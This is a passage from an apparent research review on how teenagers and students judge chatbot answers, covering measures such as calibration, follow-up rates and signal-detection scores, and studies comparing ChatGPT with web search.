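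Comparisons between strong and weak pupils need extra care because weak pupils can look more overconfident even if both groups judge themselves equally well. One reason is that a pupil who solves no problems can only misjudge their score by overestimating it, while the reverse is true for a pupil who solves them all. Another is that a pupil who makes a few unlucky slips can end up among the low scorers without lowering their estimate, because they haven't noticed the slips.

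Some school studies infer overconfidence without measuring the gap between pupils' estimated and actual performance. Abdelghani and colleagues suggest that pupils' overconfidence in their knowledge of AI may have hindered their judgement, because those who scored higher on the attitude and knowledge subscale were worse at judging prompts. This is some evidence of overconfidence, since pupils who really know ChatGPT's strengths and limitations should judge prompts better. But the subscale also covers previous use of ChatGPT and keeping up with developments in AI, and pupils can report both accurately. A high rating of their own knowledge of the science topics could also be accurate. Asking pupils at the end how many of the six problems they thought they had solved would have let the researchers measure a gap like the one in the adult study.

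### Confidence in each answer

When pupils estimate their total score, mistakes in judging individual answers can cancel out. A pupil who doubts two correct solutions and trusts two wrong ones will still estimate the total correctly. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a confidence rating after each answer.

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Of all the answers a well-calibrated pupil feels 70% sure about, 70% are correct. A pupil who gets only half of such answers right is overconfident by 20 percentage points at that level of confidence.

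To decide which chatbot answers to check, pupils need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination means feeling more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. Suppose a pupil gives each of ten answers a 60% chance of being right, and six are right. The pupil is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which four to check.

Fernandes and colleagues measured discrimination from confidence ratings on a slider with 100 steps from "unsure" to "certain". In the first experiment, average confidence was 82 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. The ends of the slider were labeled with words, not percentages, so a rating of 82 doesn't necessarily mean an 82% chance of being right. This makes it hard to calculate calibration exactly, but it doesn't affect discrimination, which depends only on which answers got higher ratings. The researchers calculated discrimination as AUC (area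 under the curve), the chance that a person was more confident in one of their correct answers than in one of their wrong ones, both picked at random, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants averaged 0.62 in the first experiment. In the second, the averages were 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, so both groups were only slightly better than chance at telling when they were right.

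School studies have used coarser ratings. Before pupils asked the chatbot a question, Clerc and colleagues had them rate their confidence on a three-point scale. Three points are too few to measure calibration, and a rating given before the chatbot replies can't measure how confident a pupil was in the answer they later accepted.

### Counting follow-up questions and checks

Behavioural measures avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how pupils see themselves. But researchers still have to decide what to count and what total to compare it with.

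The follow-up rate is the share of first answers after which a learner asks a follow-up question. In the study by Abdelghani and colleagues, 63 pupils attempted a total of 378 problems, and 14 pupils asked 22 follow-up questions between them. So 22% of pupils asked a follow-up question, and there were about 6 follow-up questions for every 100 problems. The first figure makes the pupils look much more inquisitive than the second.

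Neither figure shows how pupils reacted to bad answers, which should be measured by the share of unsatisfactory answers that led to a follow-up question. Different versions of the paper give this share as 8% and 31.8%. The higher figure equals 7 out of 22, and 7 of the 22 follow-up questions came after underspecified prompts, so it may instead be the share of follow-up questions that came after such prompts. The 8% is easier to reconcile with so few follow-up questions overall.

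Clerc and colleagues used another denominator, counting only problems on which a pupil had accepted an underspecified prompt. They calculated each pupil's follow-up rate on those problems and then averaged the rates, which gave 28% for pupils who had received no training. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 6 follow-up questions per 100 problems, because Clerc and colleagues left out the problems on which a follow-up question was least necessary.

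Their denominator also has a drawback. To protect the pupils' privacy, they didn't collect the conversations, so they treated an underspecified prompt as a sign that the answer was probably poor. In the earlier study, 31% of the answers to such prompts were good. If the proportion was similar here, a pupil who always stopped at the right moment would have a follow-up rate of about 69%, not 100%.

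The number of turns is the number of messages a learner sends on one task. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues collected 11,944 prompts for 4,920 attempts at a problem, an average of 2.4 per attempt. Most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's news release about the research. Both can be true if a minority of users sent many prompts. Studies that report an average should therefore also report at least the median or the share of tasks with only one turn. More turns don't always mean more thought, as some of the prompts in this study were greetings.

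The verification rate is the share of answers that a learner checks against another source. It is probably the hardest of these measures to obtain, because a chat log doesn't record a glance at the textbook, a question to the teacher or a search in another window. Researchers have to record the screen, watch the pupils or ask them, and when asked, some pupils may count rereading the answer as checking it. Clerc and colleagues did not measure verification. Without this measure, a low follow-up rate can look worse than it is, because a pupil who asks the chatbot nothing more after one answer may have sensibly turned to the textbook.

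Decision time is the time from when an answer appears to when the learner accepts it or moves on. Very short times are the most informative. A pupil who reads 200 words a minute needs a minute to read a 200-word answer, so a pupil who accepts it after five seconds can't have read it all. Long times are ambiguous because the pupil may be thinking hard or may be distracted.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

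The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that a learner adopts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct answers that they reject. A study needs both, because if researchers show only wrong answers, a learner who rejects every answer looks like an excellent judge.

A pupil can agree with a chatbot without relying on it. For example, a pupil who already believed, wrongly, that the oldest fossils lie near the surface may write down the same answer when the chatbot gives it. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by asking for the pupil's own answer first and recording whether it changes after the pupil sees the chatbot's. However, this is less natural, because pupils who use ChatGPT for homework often do so before they have an answer of their own.

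Calculating either rate requires deciding which chatbot answers are good. Abdelghani and colleagues graded them by hand. Clerc and colleagues used GPT-4o to check what sort of answers the suggested prompts produced and to mark the pupils' written solutions. They first compared its grades with human grades on about a tenth of the material. For the chatbot answers, agreement among the humans alone was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.83 with GPT-4o included. The automatic grades therefore seem about as good as human ones, but even careful graders disagree about some answers, so a pupil who accepts a borderline answer may count as over-reliant in one study and not in another.

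Even a reliable grade doesn't fully establish that a pupil stopped prematurely, because further searching must also have been likely to help. Researchers with access to the conversations could test this by asking the chatbot a reasonable follow-up question where the pupil stopped and grading the new answer.

### Separating skill from readiness to accept

A pupil may have a high over-reliance rate because they can't tell good answers from poor ones, or because they notice a difference but accept nearly everything anyway. Signal detection theory provides a separate score for each cause.

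Call a good answer that the pupil accepts a hit, and a poor answer that they accept a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of good answers accepted. The false-alarm rate is the share of poor answers accepted, which is the same as the over-reliance rate if accepting an answer means adopting it. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity and acceptance bias are then

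d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)].

For example, a pupil who accepts 84% of good answers and 50% of poor ones has a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. Another who accepts 50% of good answers and 16% of poor ones also has a d′ of 1, but a c of +0.5. The two are equally good at telling good answers from poor ones, but the first tends to accept answers and the second tends to reject them. Warning the first pupil to be more careful might be enough. A pupil with a d′ of 0 has to learn what a good answer looks like, because a warning would make them reject more answers, good and poor alike.

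Now take an invented pupil who judges six answers, as in the French studies, and accepts all three good ones and two of the three poor ones. The hit rate is 1, and z(1) is infinite, so researchers have to replace extreme rates. Abdelghani and colleagues used a correction of 0.5/6, which turns 1 into 0.917 and 0 into 0.083. The false-alarm rate is 2/3. This gives

d′ = z(0.917) − z(0.667) = 1.38 − 0.43 = 0.95

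c = −½ (1.38 + 0.43) = −0.91.

The pupil seems fairly good at telling answers apart and very ready to accept them. But a single decision can change the result completely, as the scores for a pupil who accepts all three good answers show:

| Poor answers accepted | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.81 | −0.48 | 0.42 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.95 | −0.91 | 0.42 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −1.38 | 1.00 |

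If the pupil accepts one more poor answer, d′ drops from 0.95 to 0. The correction also has a large effect. Many researchers would divide 0.5 by the three good answers instead of by all six, which would make the hit rate 0.833 and d′ 0.54.

The last column shows β, another measure of bias, which Clerc and colleagues reported instead of c. In its usual form, β is e to the power of d′ × c, and a value of 1 means no bias. A pupil who accepts all six answers has a β of 1, as does one who judges all six correctly. When d′ is near zero, β stays close to 1 however readily a pupil accepts answers, so c is the better measure of early acceptance.

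Studies also differ in what they count as acceptance. For prompts, Abdelghani and colleagues used pupils' opinions of the suggestions, even if the pupils didn't use them, while Clerc and colleagues used the decision to use a prompt. A pupil who recognises a good prompt but prefers to write their own therefore scores a hit in the first study and a miss in the second. For answers, Abdelghani and colleagues asked pupils to rate each one from 1 to 3 and counted both 2 and 3 as acceptance. Counting only 3 would have made the same pupils look more cautious. Pupils also received different numbers of good and poor answers, depending partly on their own prompts. For a pupil who got only one poor answer, the uncorrected false-alarm rate can only be 0 or 1.

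With only six decisions per pupil, much of the difference between pupils' scores may be luck. If no pupil could tell good answers from poor ones and each accepted three quarters of all answers, 31% would still, by chance, accept more of the three good answers than of the three poor ones and get a d′ of at least 0.86. The standard deviation of all the pupils' scores would be about 1. Luck alone could therefore have produced the standard deviation of 0.8 that Abdelghani and colleagues found for judging prompts and took as a sign of substantial individual differences.

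Reducing the typical error in one pupil's d′ to about 0.3 would take roughly 40 good and 40 poor answers per pupil, far more than fits into a lesson. The mean across 63 pupils is much more reliable, with a typical error of only about 0.12, because lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel out. Six problems per pupil can therefore show whether a class as a whole does better than chance, but not which pupils need help.

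## Observations of pupils working with ChatGPT

Few researchers have watched teenagers use a chatbot and also graded the answers it gave them. Abdelghani and colleagues did both in the French study that includes Yara's fossil problem (first version May 2025, revised March 2026). Their pupils almost always stopped after one answer and got about half of the problems wrong. The reason they stopped is less clear, because they often did so even after giving the answer the lowest possible rating.

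### Six problems in an hour

The researchers recruited 73 pupils from four middle schools in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region and excluded ten who hadn't finished the tasks or questionnaires. The other 63 worked in groups of ten, on laptops with ChatGPT 3.5 already open, and had an hour to solve six science problems. Each pupil's problems came from a pool of twelve, so that neighbours wouldn't all be solving the same ones. Science teachers had confirmed that the topics and difficulty suited the age group.

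For each problem, pupils first said how confident they were of knowing the answer. They then judged the suggested prompt and decided whether to use it or write their own. After that, they used ChatGPT and rated each reply from 1 to 3 before writing up a solution.

The pupils were probably more careful than usual because the researchers had told them that the study was about how they ask questions, and could read every message. Other features of the study made a second question less attractive, since it meant another rating to fill in, pupils had only ten minutes for each problem, and the work didn't count towards a school grade. Pupils preparing for a test might ask more questions than these did, while pupils rushing through homework might ask just as few.

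### How often the first answer was the last

Pupils asked only 22 follow-up questions on 378 problems, so they stopped at ChatGPT's first answer on at least 356 problems, or 94%. The true share could be slightly higher, because some pupils may have asked several follow-up questions about the same problem. It can't be above 96%, since 14 pupils each asked at least one follow-up question. The other 49 pupils asked one question about each of their six problems. The researchers logged 400 questions in all, which fits one question per problem plus the 22 follow-up questions.

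The rate of early acceptance must be lower than this stopping rate, because some pupils stopped at an answer they considered useless. Others may have asked a neighbour or relied on what they remembered from class.

The pupils' solutions allow a rough estimate of how many stops were premature. On average, pupils solved 51% of the problems, which leaves about 185 wrong solutions. At most 22 of these were on problems where the pupil asked a follow-up question, so on at least 163 problems, or 43% of the total, a pupil asked one question and then wrote a wrong solution. (The numbers are approximate, partly because the researchers left out solutions that pupils had copied directly from ChatGPT.) Most of these stops were probably premature, because the researchers had confirmed beforehand that ChatGPT could solve the problems when prompted well, but some pupils may have received a good answer and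 misunderstood it.

By the same reasoning, up to 193 of the 356 early stops, or 54%, could have led to a correct solution. In those cases, stopping early did the pupils no harm, at least on that problem. The rate of premature termination was therefore probably closer to half of all problems than to 94%. With a current chatbot instead of ChatGPT 3.5, stopping early would probably lead to fewer wrong solutions.

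Of the 22 follow-up questions, 11 came after prompts that pupils had written themselves, 7 after underspecified suggestions and 4 after well-specified ones. This fits Ronfard and colleagues' suggestion that people who put effort into a question are better able to see what is missing from the answer. But diligent pupils may simply be more likely both to write their own prompts and to ask follow-up questions.

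The pupils' main difficulty persisted when they wrote their own prompts. ChatGPT adequately answered these prompts more often than the underspecified suggestions, but less often than the well-specified ones. The pupils evidently added some of the missing information but not all of it.

### Ratings that hardly depended on quality

Pupils gave a rating of 2 or 3 to 75.9% of the good answers and 71.4% of the poor ones. If we treat these as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a single judge, then

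d′ = z(0.759) − z(0.714) = 0.70 − 0.57 ≈ 0.14

c = −½ (0.70 + 0.57) ≈ −0.63.

A d′ of 0.14 is close to chance, and a c of −0.63 is a strong tendency to accept answers. Abdelghani and colleagues also calculated d′ for each pupil separately and found a mean of 0.07, with a standard deviation of 1.2. With 63 pupils, the margin of error is about 0.3 either way. The result is therefore consistent with a slight average ability to tell good answers from poor ones, but not with a d′ anywhere near 1.

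However, this depends on what a rating of 2 means. The instructions described it as an answer with general or incomplete information that doesn't exactly solve the exercise. A pupil who gives a 2 to the reply about "tens of metres" has judged it correctly, but the researchers count this as accepting a poor answer. A pupil who gave every good answer a 3 and every vague one a 2 would make no mistakes, yet would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100% and a d′ of 0, the same as a pupil who believed everything.

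The French pupils were not that good at judging answers. According to the first version of the paper, they tended to give even poor answers a 3. They also misjudged answers to problems they had felt very confident they knew how to solve, so feeling that they knew the subject did little to protect them. The 71.4% must include some pupils who recognised a vague answer as vague, so it shouldn't be read as the share of poor answers that pupils believed.

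The lowest rating is easier to interpret, because it meant that the answer was of no use for the task. Pupils gave it to 24% of good answers and 29% of poor ones, or roughly 96 to 114 of the 400 answers. They asked only 22 follow-up questions, so at least 74 times a pupil rated an answer useless and asked ChatGPT nothing more about the problem. Besides the reasons given earlier, such as not expecting a better answer from a second try, the pupils may have run short of time or decided to write from memory.

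These numbers also make the first version's follow-up rate of 8% more plausible than the revised version's 31.8%. Even if every follow-up question came after an answer with the lowest rating, pupils would have followed up on at most 23% of those answers, so 31.8% cannot be the overall rate.

The few pupils who followed up on poor answers tended to solve more problems, even after the researchers controlled for how many good answers each pupil had received. Following up may have helped them, or they may have been stronger pupils who would have done better anyway.

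### Attitudes that went with poorer judgement

Pupils who said they knew ChatGPT well and used it often were somewhat worse at judging both prompts and answers (correlation −0.30 for each). Pupils who scored higher on the metacognition questionnaire tended to judge prompts better (0.30). Their scores were less closely linked to how well they judged answers (0.20), and that link could easily be due to chance. Pupils who were less concerned about ethics and fairness asked fewer follow-up questions after poor answers (−0.26), but the fairness subscale combines such different opinions that it is hard to say which one matters.

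None of these links is strong. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the differences between pupils. With seven questionnaire scores (six subscales and metacognition) and three measures of behaviour, there were also 21 possible correlations. If there were no real links, about one of the 21 would still pass the usual test for statistical significance by chance. The result for fairness only just passes, with a p-value of 0.044.

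The other p-values may be too low. For the link between knowledge of ChatGPT and judging prompts, the paper reports a p-value of 0.018 and describes it as corrected for multiple testing. But an uncorrected test of a correlation of −0.30 among 63 pupils already gives about 0.017.

Pupils who judged prompts well also judged answers well, with a correlation of 0.86. This is surprisingly high for two scores that each depend on about six decisions. Some of the correlation may come from the scoring, because a pupil who chooses good prompts may receive no poor answers. If the researchers then set the false-alarm rate to zero, that pupil will look like an excellent judge of answers.

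The trust subscale is not among the reported predictors of judgement or follow-up questions, so the study does not directly support the idea that pupils stop early because they trust ChatGPT. Trust may still matter, because in a group of 63 a correlation weaker than about 0.25 would not have been statistically significant.

### Seven groups in a physics laboratory

Pupils who work in groups have to talk to each other, which makes it easier to follow how they reason about an answer. Ratings don't reveal this. For *Generative AI as a lab partner*, Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024) filmed 19 Swedish high-school pupils during a physics experiment in March 2024. The pupils were in their second or third year, when most are 17 to 19, so some were adults. Six groups of three and one pupil working alone used the free version of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5.

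Two loudspeakers facing each other produced ultrasound at 40,000 vibrations per second. Their sound waves can hold a small piece of polystyrene in the air only when the loudspeakers are certain distances apart. The pupils could work out the wavelength λ from these distances and multiply it by the frequency f to get the speed of sound, v = fλ. At 344 metres per second, for example, the wavelength is 8.6 millimetres. The researchers left the equations out of the instructions and didn't answer questions about the physics, so that the groups would need ChatGPT.

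Four of the seven groups asked ChatGPT simple questions and followed up little or not at all. One of these groups, of third-year pupils, got stuck on the calculation near the end of the session. They asked ChatGPT for the speed of sound at 22 degrees Celsius, and it gave 344 metres per second. They dropped their own calculation and agreed that this was about what they would have found. One pupil called it "a good average of previous research results".

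ChatGPT's answer was correct, but the task was for the pupils to determine the speed of sound from their own measurements. A figure from elsewhere can't show whether those measurements were any good or what the pupils should have done with them. The French researchers judged answers by whether they contained what the task required, and by that standard the pupils stopped too early. Someone who graded ChatGPT's answers only for accuracy would consider the early stop harmless.

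Another group did ask a follow-up question and may have been worse off for it. After asking what acoustic levitation is, a pupil asked ChatGPT to explain it to a high-school student. ChatGPT compared it to keeping a ball in the air by blowing on it from below, and the group was satisfied. But the comparison leaves out what the pupils needed to understand, which is why there is a second loudspeaker above and why the polystyrene floats only at certain distances.

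Two groups questioned ChatGPT more thoroughly. One was a group of third-year pupils on the most advanced physics course. When ChatGPT gave them two formulas for the speed of sound, they tried both. The first gave about 2,000 metres per second and the second 344, and they knew enough to see that the second was more reasonable. They also asked similar questions in new chats and compared the answers. This helps to find contradictions, although a chatbot can make the same mistake twice.

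The other group, in its second year, knew much less about waves. These pupils handled the measurements and calculations well, then asked ChatGPT four questions about how sound can counteract gravity, discussing its answers in between. At first they thought that the waves from the two loudspeakers sometimes strengthened each other, which is close to the correct explanation. By the end they believed that air particles were pushing the polystyrene up from below. Teachers usually recommend asking follow-up questions and discussing the answers, but these pupils didn't know enough physics to judge the replies, and asking more questions led them further from the right answer.

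These examples come from seven groups, so they can't show how common each pattern is. But a group's general opinion of ChatGPT may not predict how the group uses it. Before the experiment, all the groups said that chatbots were bad at mathematics, including the group that later replaced its own calculation with ChatGPT's figure. Afterwards, most groups said that ChatGPT's answers had seemed reliable and that they felt no need to check the theoretical ones.

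Pupils in *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning CSP* (2026), a study of computer science learning, also seldom raised reliability themselves. Only one pupil who commented on ChatGPT questioned its credibility, after noticing that it made something up. The others may have trusted it, or may just have had more to say about its convenience.

### Longer conversations in other classrooms

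Pupils in other lessons sent many more messages, but whether this makes the French results unusual depends on what those messages were for.

Klar (2024), in *How should we teach chatbot interaction to students?*, recorded the screens of eight German pupils aged 15 to 18 as they used GPT-3.5 to research a topic of their choice in July 2023. Six of them asked a total of 44 questions, and Klar counted only one as a follow-up question. She put requests to clarify a concept (4) and to adapt an answer (12), such as "Make it easier", into separate categories. If all of these came after an earlier answer on the same topic, the total under this report's broader definition would be 17, and most of the pupils' questions would still stand alone.

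The screen recordings also show what the pupils did outside the chat. Five of the eight searched the web, 12 times in total, and one of them alternated between web search and the chatbot. Another pupil had the chatbot write a profile of the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar and then read this one answer in depth. From the chat log alone, this pupil would seem to have done barely any work.

Requests to adapt an answer are common, but they may do little for learning. Klar (2025), in *Using ChatGPT is easy, using it effectively is tough?*, studied 106 secondary school pupils. Those without guidance sent an average of 2.5 such requests, and those given guidance and adjustable settings sent 6.0, but both groups learned about the same amount. A pupil may ask for a shorter answer because the first one was too long, without considering whether it was right.

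The same difficulty arises with writing assignments. In *Prompting for Scaffolding*, Sørhaug (2026) analysed 895 prompts from 108 Norwegian pupils aged roughly 11 to 18. The pupils used chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and, in some classes, GPT-4o mini. Only 71 of the prompts, or 8%, were what Sørhaug calls follow-up clarifications, which ask the chatbot to expand, simplify or adjust an earlier reply. These clarifications made up 18% of prompts in elementary school and 6% in both lower and upper secondary school. The youngest group had only 20 pupils, so the higher share may reflect their classes and assignments more than their age.

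Each prompt could belong to only one category, so the 8% leaves out some follow-up questions. One pupil asked for a story idea, then for another suggestion with less text. Sørhaug presents this exchange as an example of requests for information, but the second prompt is clearly also a follow-up to an answer the pupil didn't want to use.

Other long conversations contained little questioning. An upper secondary pupil asked how to introduce an essay and received a finished introduction. The pupil then switched to having the chatbot write the essay paragraph by paragraph. A count of turns would make this pupil look persistent, even though the pupil accepted the first answer to each request.

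The largest collection of classroom conversations comes from Liechtenstein. *Thematic and Task-Based Categorization of K-12 GenAI Usages with Hierarchical Topic Modeling* (Schneider, Hasler and colleagues, 2025) examines 17,294 messages from August 2024 to June 2025, when schools there were trying out GPT-4o. The messages come from 1,339 conversations, with an average of 13 messages each. If the chatbot wrote about half of them, people typed six or seven messages per conversation, far more than the French pupils typed per problem.

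But the users included teachers, who used the chatbot to plan lessons, and the anonymous logs don't show which users were teachers. The average also includes some very long conversations, five of them with more than 120 messages, probably because people started new tasks without opening a new chat. The evidence shows that people in schools use chatbots for more than single questions, but not how often teenagers stop at the first answer.

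Logs can exaggerate early stopping. When Schneider and colleagues removed duplicates among the opening prompts, 1,014 of the 1,339 conversations remained. They point out that a user may paste the same prompt again to get a different answer if the first is unsatisfactory. A pupil who does this in a new chat has rejected the first answer, but the log shows two conversations with one question each. But the log looks the same when two classmates paste in the same assignment.

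*Regulating the AI Tutor* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), a more recent study, examines what pupils write when they can't stop after one message. In it, 98 German pupils aged 14 and 15 practised mathematics with a tutor based on the language model Mistral Large. The researchers presented the session as practice for an upcoming exam. Pupils had to send at least six messages about the task, so the study can't show how many would have stopped after one. Half sent no more than seven, which suggests that many left soon after meeting the requirement.

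On average, 73% of a pupil's messages were requests for help. Pupils described what they did or didn't understand in only 6% of their messages, and judged one of the tutor's replies in 3%. More than half never described their understanding, and more than half never judged a reply. Before the chat, about 70% had said that they wanted to check their understanding, but the typical pupil never asked the tutor to check anything.

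The percentages are provisional because an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted the messages into these categories and the researchers had not yet finished checking its work. Pupils can also judge an answer in ways the chat doesn't record, such as spotting a mistake in a worked example and correcting it on paper.

The pupils did worse on a test after the session (57%) than on one before it (68%), but this is weak evidence that the tutor harmed their learning. The first test contained linear and quadratic problems, whereas the second was on mathematical modelling, which may have been harder. The study also had no group that practised without the tutor.

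### Conversations that end without a complaint

People sometimes leave a chatbot after a bad answer without saying anything is wrong. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, noticed this in the chat histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, which contain 10,536 messages from an academic year. All the students were at least 18, so the findings concern young adults who had chosen to use ChatGPT, mostly outside any experiment.

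In one conversation, a student was looking for recent young adult fiction, and ChatGPT recommended a novel that doesn't exist, giving a plot summary and a publication date. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left. Other conversations ended similarly after ChatGPT had given citations it couldn't support or mentioned the limits of its knowledge.

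Ammari and colleagues interpret these departures as quiet distrust, in which students give up on an unpromising source and look elsewhere. This is plausible, but the student may equally have believed the novel existed and gone to a library to ask for it, which would leave the same record. The researchers found open doubts about ChatGPT's reliability in only 7 of the 36 histories. Routine requests usually took one or two turns, while conversations in which students corrected ChatGPT's mistakes were much longer.

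We therefore can't tell from a chat log whether someone who asked only one question was satisfied with the answer. The French study has an advantage because the pupils, aged 14 and 15, had to rate each answer before moving on. At least 74 times, they gave an answer the lowest rating and asked nothing further, so they seem to have left quietly as the undergraduates did. Unlike the undergraduates, these pupils still had to hand in a solution.

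## Comparisons of chatbots with web search

The French pupils stopped at ChatGPT's first answer on about 94% of their problems, but this doesn't show that the chatbot made them stop. They might have stopped just as soon with a search engine, after copying a sentence from the first result. To find out whether chatbots shorten inquiry, researchers have to give similar people the same task with different tools.

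The experiments below measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: how much time people spend, how many sources they open, and how well they understand the subject afterwards. A pupil who spends ten seconds learning from a chatbot that the oldest fossils lie in the deepest layer, and opens no other source, may understand Yara's picture as well as a classmate who has read three museum websites. Nearly all the participants were university students or other adults, so the results are only indirect evidence about teenagers.

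### Time and number of questions

Four experiments let people decide for themselves when to stop, at least within certain limits.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 American adults choose between two cars, five times in a row. The participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and needed the car with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered each question separately.

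Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, asked 60 adults (average age 29) to answer 12 questions in 75 to 100 words each, on topics such as environmental threats to sea turtles. Half used Google without its AI summaries. The other half used Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, and could check its answers on the web.

Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tested 96 vocational college students aged 18 to 25. The students worked on a problem about after-sales rules in online shopping, then a similar one, using ChatGPT (GPT-5.3), the search engine Bing, or both. Bing showed no AI answers. The researchers told all three groups to check what they found.

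Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, had 20 university students aged 18 to 26 learn how the internet works and how the power grid works, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other. Students had up to ten minutes for each topic and then wrote an essay. At the time, ChatGPT did not search the web and Google did not write answers.

The table gives the averages, with the chatbot first:

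| Study | Time | Questions or searches | Sources opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | 1.6 v 3.4 minutes per choice | 1.9 v 2.5 per choice | Not reported |
| Marois and colleagues | 3.5 v 4.0 minutes per question | 1.4 v 1.8 per question | 0.6 v 1.5 websites per question |
| Ma and colleagues | 24.2 v 29.1 minutes for both tasks | Not reported | 0.9 v 4.8 clicks on sources |
| Divekar and colleagues | No reliable difference | 4.1 v 3.2 per topic | None v 5.5 websites per topic |

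The tool built on GPT-3.5 halved the time per choice, probably because it could give the measurements and do the division in one reply. The chatbots in the other experiments saved less time or none. The half-minute difference in the study by Marois and colleagues could easily be due to chance. Their participants had to produce a paragraph whichever tool they used, which may have taken much of the time.

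The times from the Chinese study should be read with some caution. Students had at most 30 minutes for the two tasks, and those using Bing took 29.1 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4.1. Both figures can be right only if at least one student finished in about 12 minutes or less while most of the others used nearly all their time. Yet Ma and colleagues report no severe outliers. If many students ran out of time, the experiment may also understate how long they would have searched without the limit.

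People who ask fewer questions aren't necessarily inquiring less. Comparing two cars takes four measurements and some arithmetic, and a person can ask a chatbot for all of it in one question. Spatharioti and colleagues scored each query from 1 to 5 by how many elements of the task it included, such as a car, a dimension or the calculation. Chatbot queries averaged 3.4 and search engine queries 1.8, so the chatbot users asked for more at once.

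Students in the study by Divekar and colleagues typed slightly more questions to ChatGPT than to Google, although that difference may also be chance. Of their roughly 80 messages to ChatGPT, 11 referred back to something it had already written, such as a request to turn earlier information into one essay. Some students, with ten minutes to fill and an essay to write, evidently continued the conversation. People don't inevitably stop after a chatbot's first answer, and whether they do probably depends a great deal on the task.

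### Fewer sources, unless people have both tools

In some of these experiments, chatbot users opened fewer sources because the study restricted their access to them. Ma and colleagues barred the ChatGPT group from visiting external websites, so its 0.9 clicks reflect mainly what the interface offered. The group could still ask ChatGPT for a second source for the same claim, and 25% did so at least once. The researchers counted this as an attempt at verification, although these students were still relying on ChatGPT to check its own answers.

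Marois and colleagues ran a fairer test, since their chatbot users could search the web whenever they wanted. Of the 27 users in the analysis, 17 checked at least one answer and 10 never did. Those who checked typically did so for a minority of the 12 questions, so most answers went unchecked despite easy access to the web.

The people who used only Google were not especially thorough either. They visited an average of 1.5 websites per question, so they must often have stopped at a single page. They copied their whole answer from the web unchanged on 49% of the questions. The chatbot users did this on 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Without the Google group for comparison, readers might have blamed the chatbot for the copying.

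The Chinese students who had both ChatGPT and Bing clicked on 5.7 sources on average, at least as many as those who had only Bing. They took about two minutes less than the Bing group, and 78% of them tried to compare sources. However, the researchers had explicitly told these students to check, and pupils at home may use both tools without any such instruction.

Students who had only ChatGPT also copied the most, with 44% pasting some of its text into their answers, compared with 13% of those who had both tools and none of those who had only Bing. A chatbot's reply already answers the question, so it is easier to paste than a web page that covers the subject more generally. This may explain why students copied less when they had to combine information from several places.

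### Mistakes that pass unnoticed

Opening fewer sources does little harm if the chatbot is right. Early experiments therefore looked at what happens when it is wrong.

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave 39 university students in physics and related subjects 30 minutes to solve four hard problems adapted from the Physics Olympiad. The 27 students who used ChatGPT 3.5 were 23 on average and scored 1.0 out of 12 points. The 12 who used a search engine were about a year older and scored 1.8. The ChatGPT group copied and pasted 42% of its prompts, while the search engine group copied and pasted 4% of its searches.

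Both groups did so badly that the difference in scores says little about how useful either tool normally is. The researchers had deliberately chosen problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly, and they recruited most of the search group online, while the ChatGPT group came in person. The students' ratings of ChatGPT's answers are more informative. Leaving out neutral ratings, as the researchers apparently did, students approved of 91% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. If we treat these as the hit rate and the false-alarm rate of a single judge, then

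d′ = z(0.91) − z(0.57) = 1.34 − 0.18 = 1.16

c = −½ (1.34 + 0.18) = −0.76.

These students were much better at telling good answers from bad ones than the French 14- and 15-year-olds, whose d′ was about 0.14. They knew far more about the subject, though the two studies also used different rating scales. But they were just as inclined to accept what they read, so they still approved more than half of the wrong answers.

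Spatharioti and colleagues compared easy and misleading tasks in one experiment, in which people chose between pairs of cars using either a chatbot or a search engine. On the first four pairs, GPT-3.5 was usually right. People chose correctly about 95% of the time with the chatbot and 92% with the search engine, so searching took longer without improving accuracy. The fifth pair included a Toyota whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, because it confused the figures for seats up and seats down. On this pair, the search group chose correctly 93% of the time and the chatbot group 47%.

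All 51 chatbot users ended up with the choice the chatbot's answers supported. The 24 who received accurate answers chose correctly, and the 27 who received wrong ones chose wrongly. By this count, the over-reliance rate was 100%. None of the 27 rephrased the question or asked again about one of the measurements.

As with the French pupils, how people asked made a big difference to the answer they got. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all chose correctly, apparently because they received accurate replies throughout, not because they had become suspicious. The replies were probably accurate because these people asked for one measurement at a time. Among those who sent only one query, most who pasted in the whole question got a wrong answer, while those who put it in their own words tended to get a right one.

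Whether a search engine is worth using to avoid such mistakes depends on how common they are. If one task in five is misleading, as in this experiment, using the search engine leads to about 7 more correct answers in every 100 choices and takes about 180 minutes longer. Spending about 26 minutes per extra correct choice seems reasonable for buying a car but not for most homework questions. With current models, each extra correct choice probably takes even longer.

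### What people learn when the answers are right

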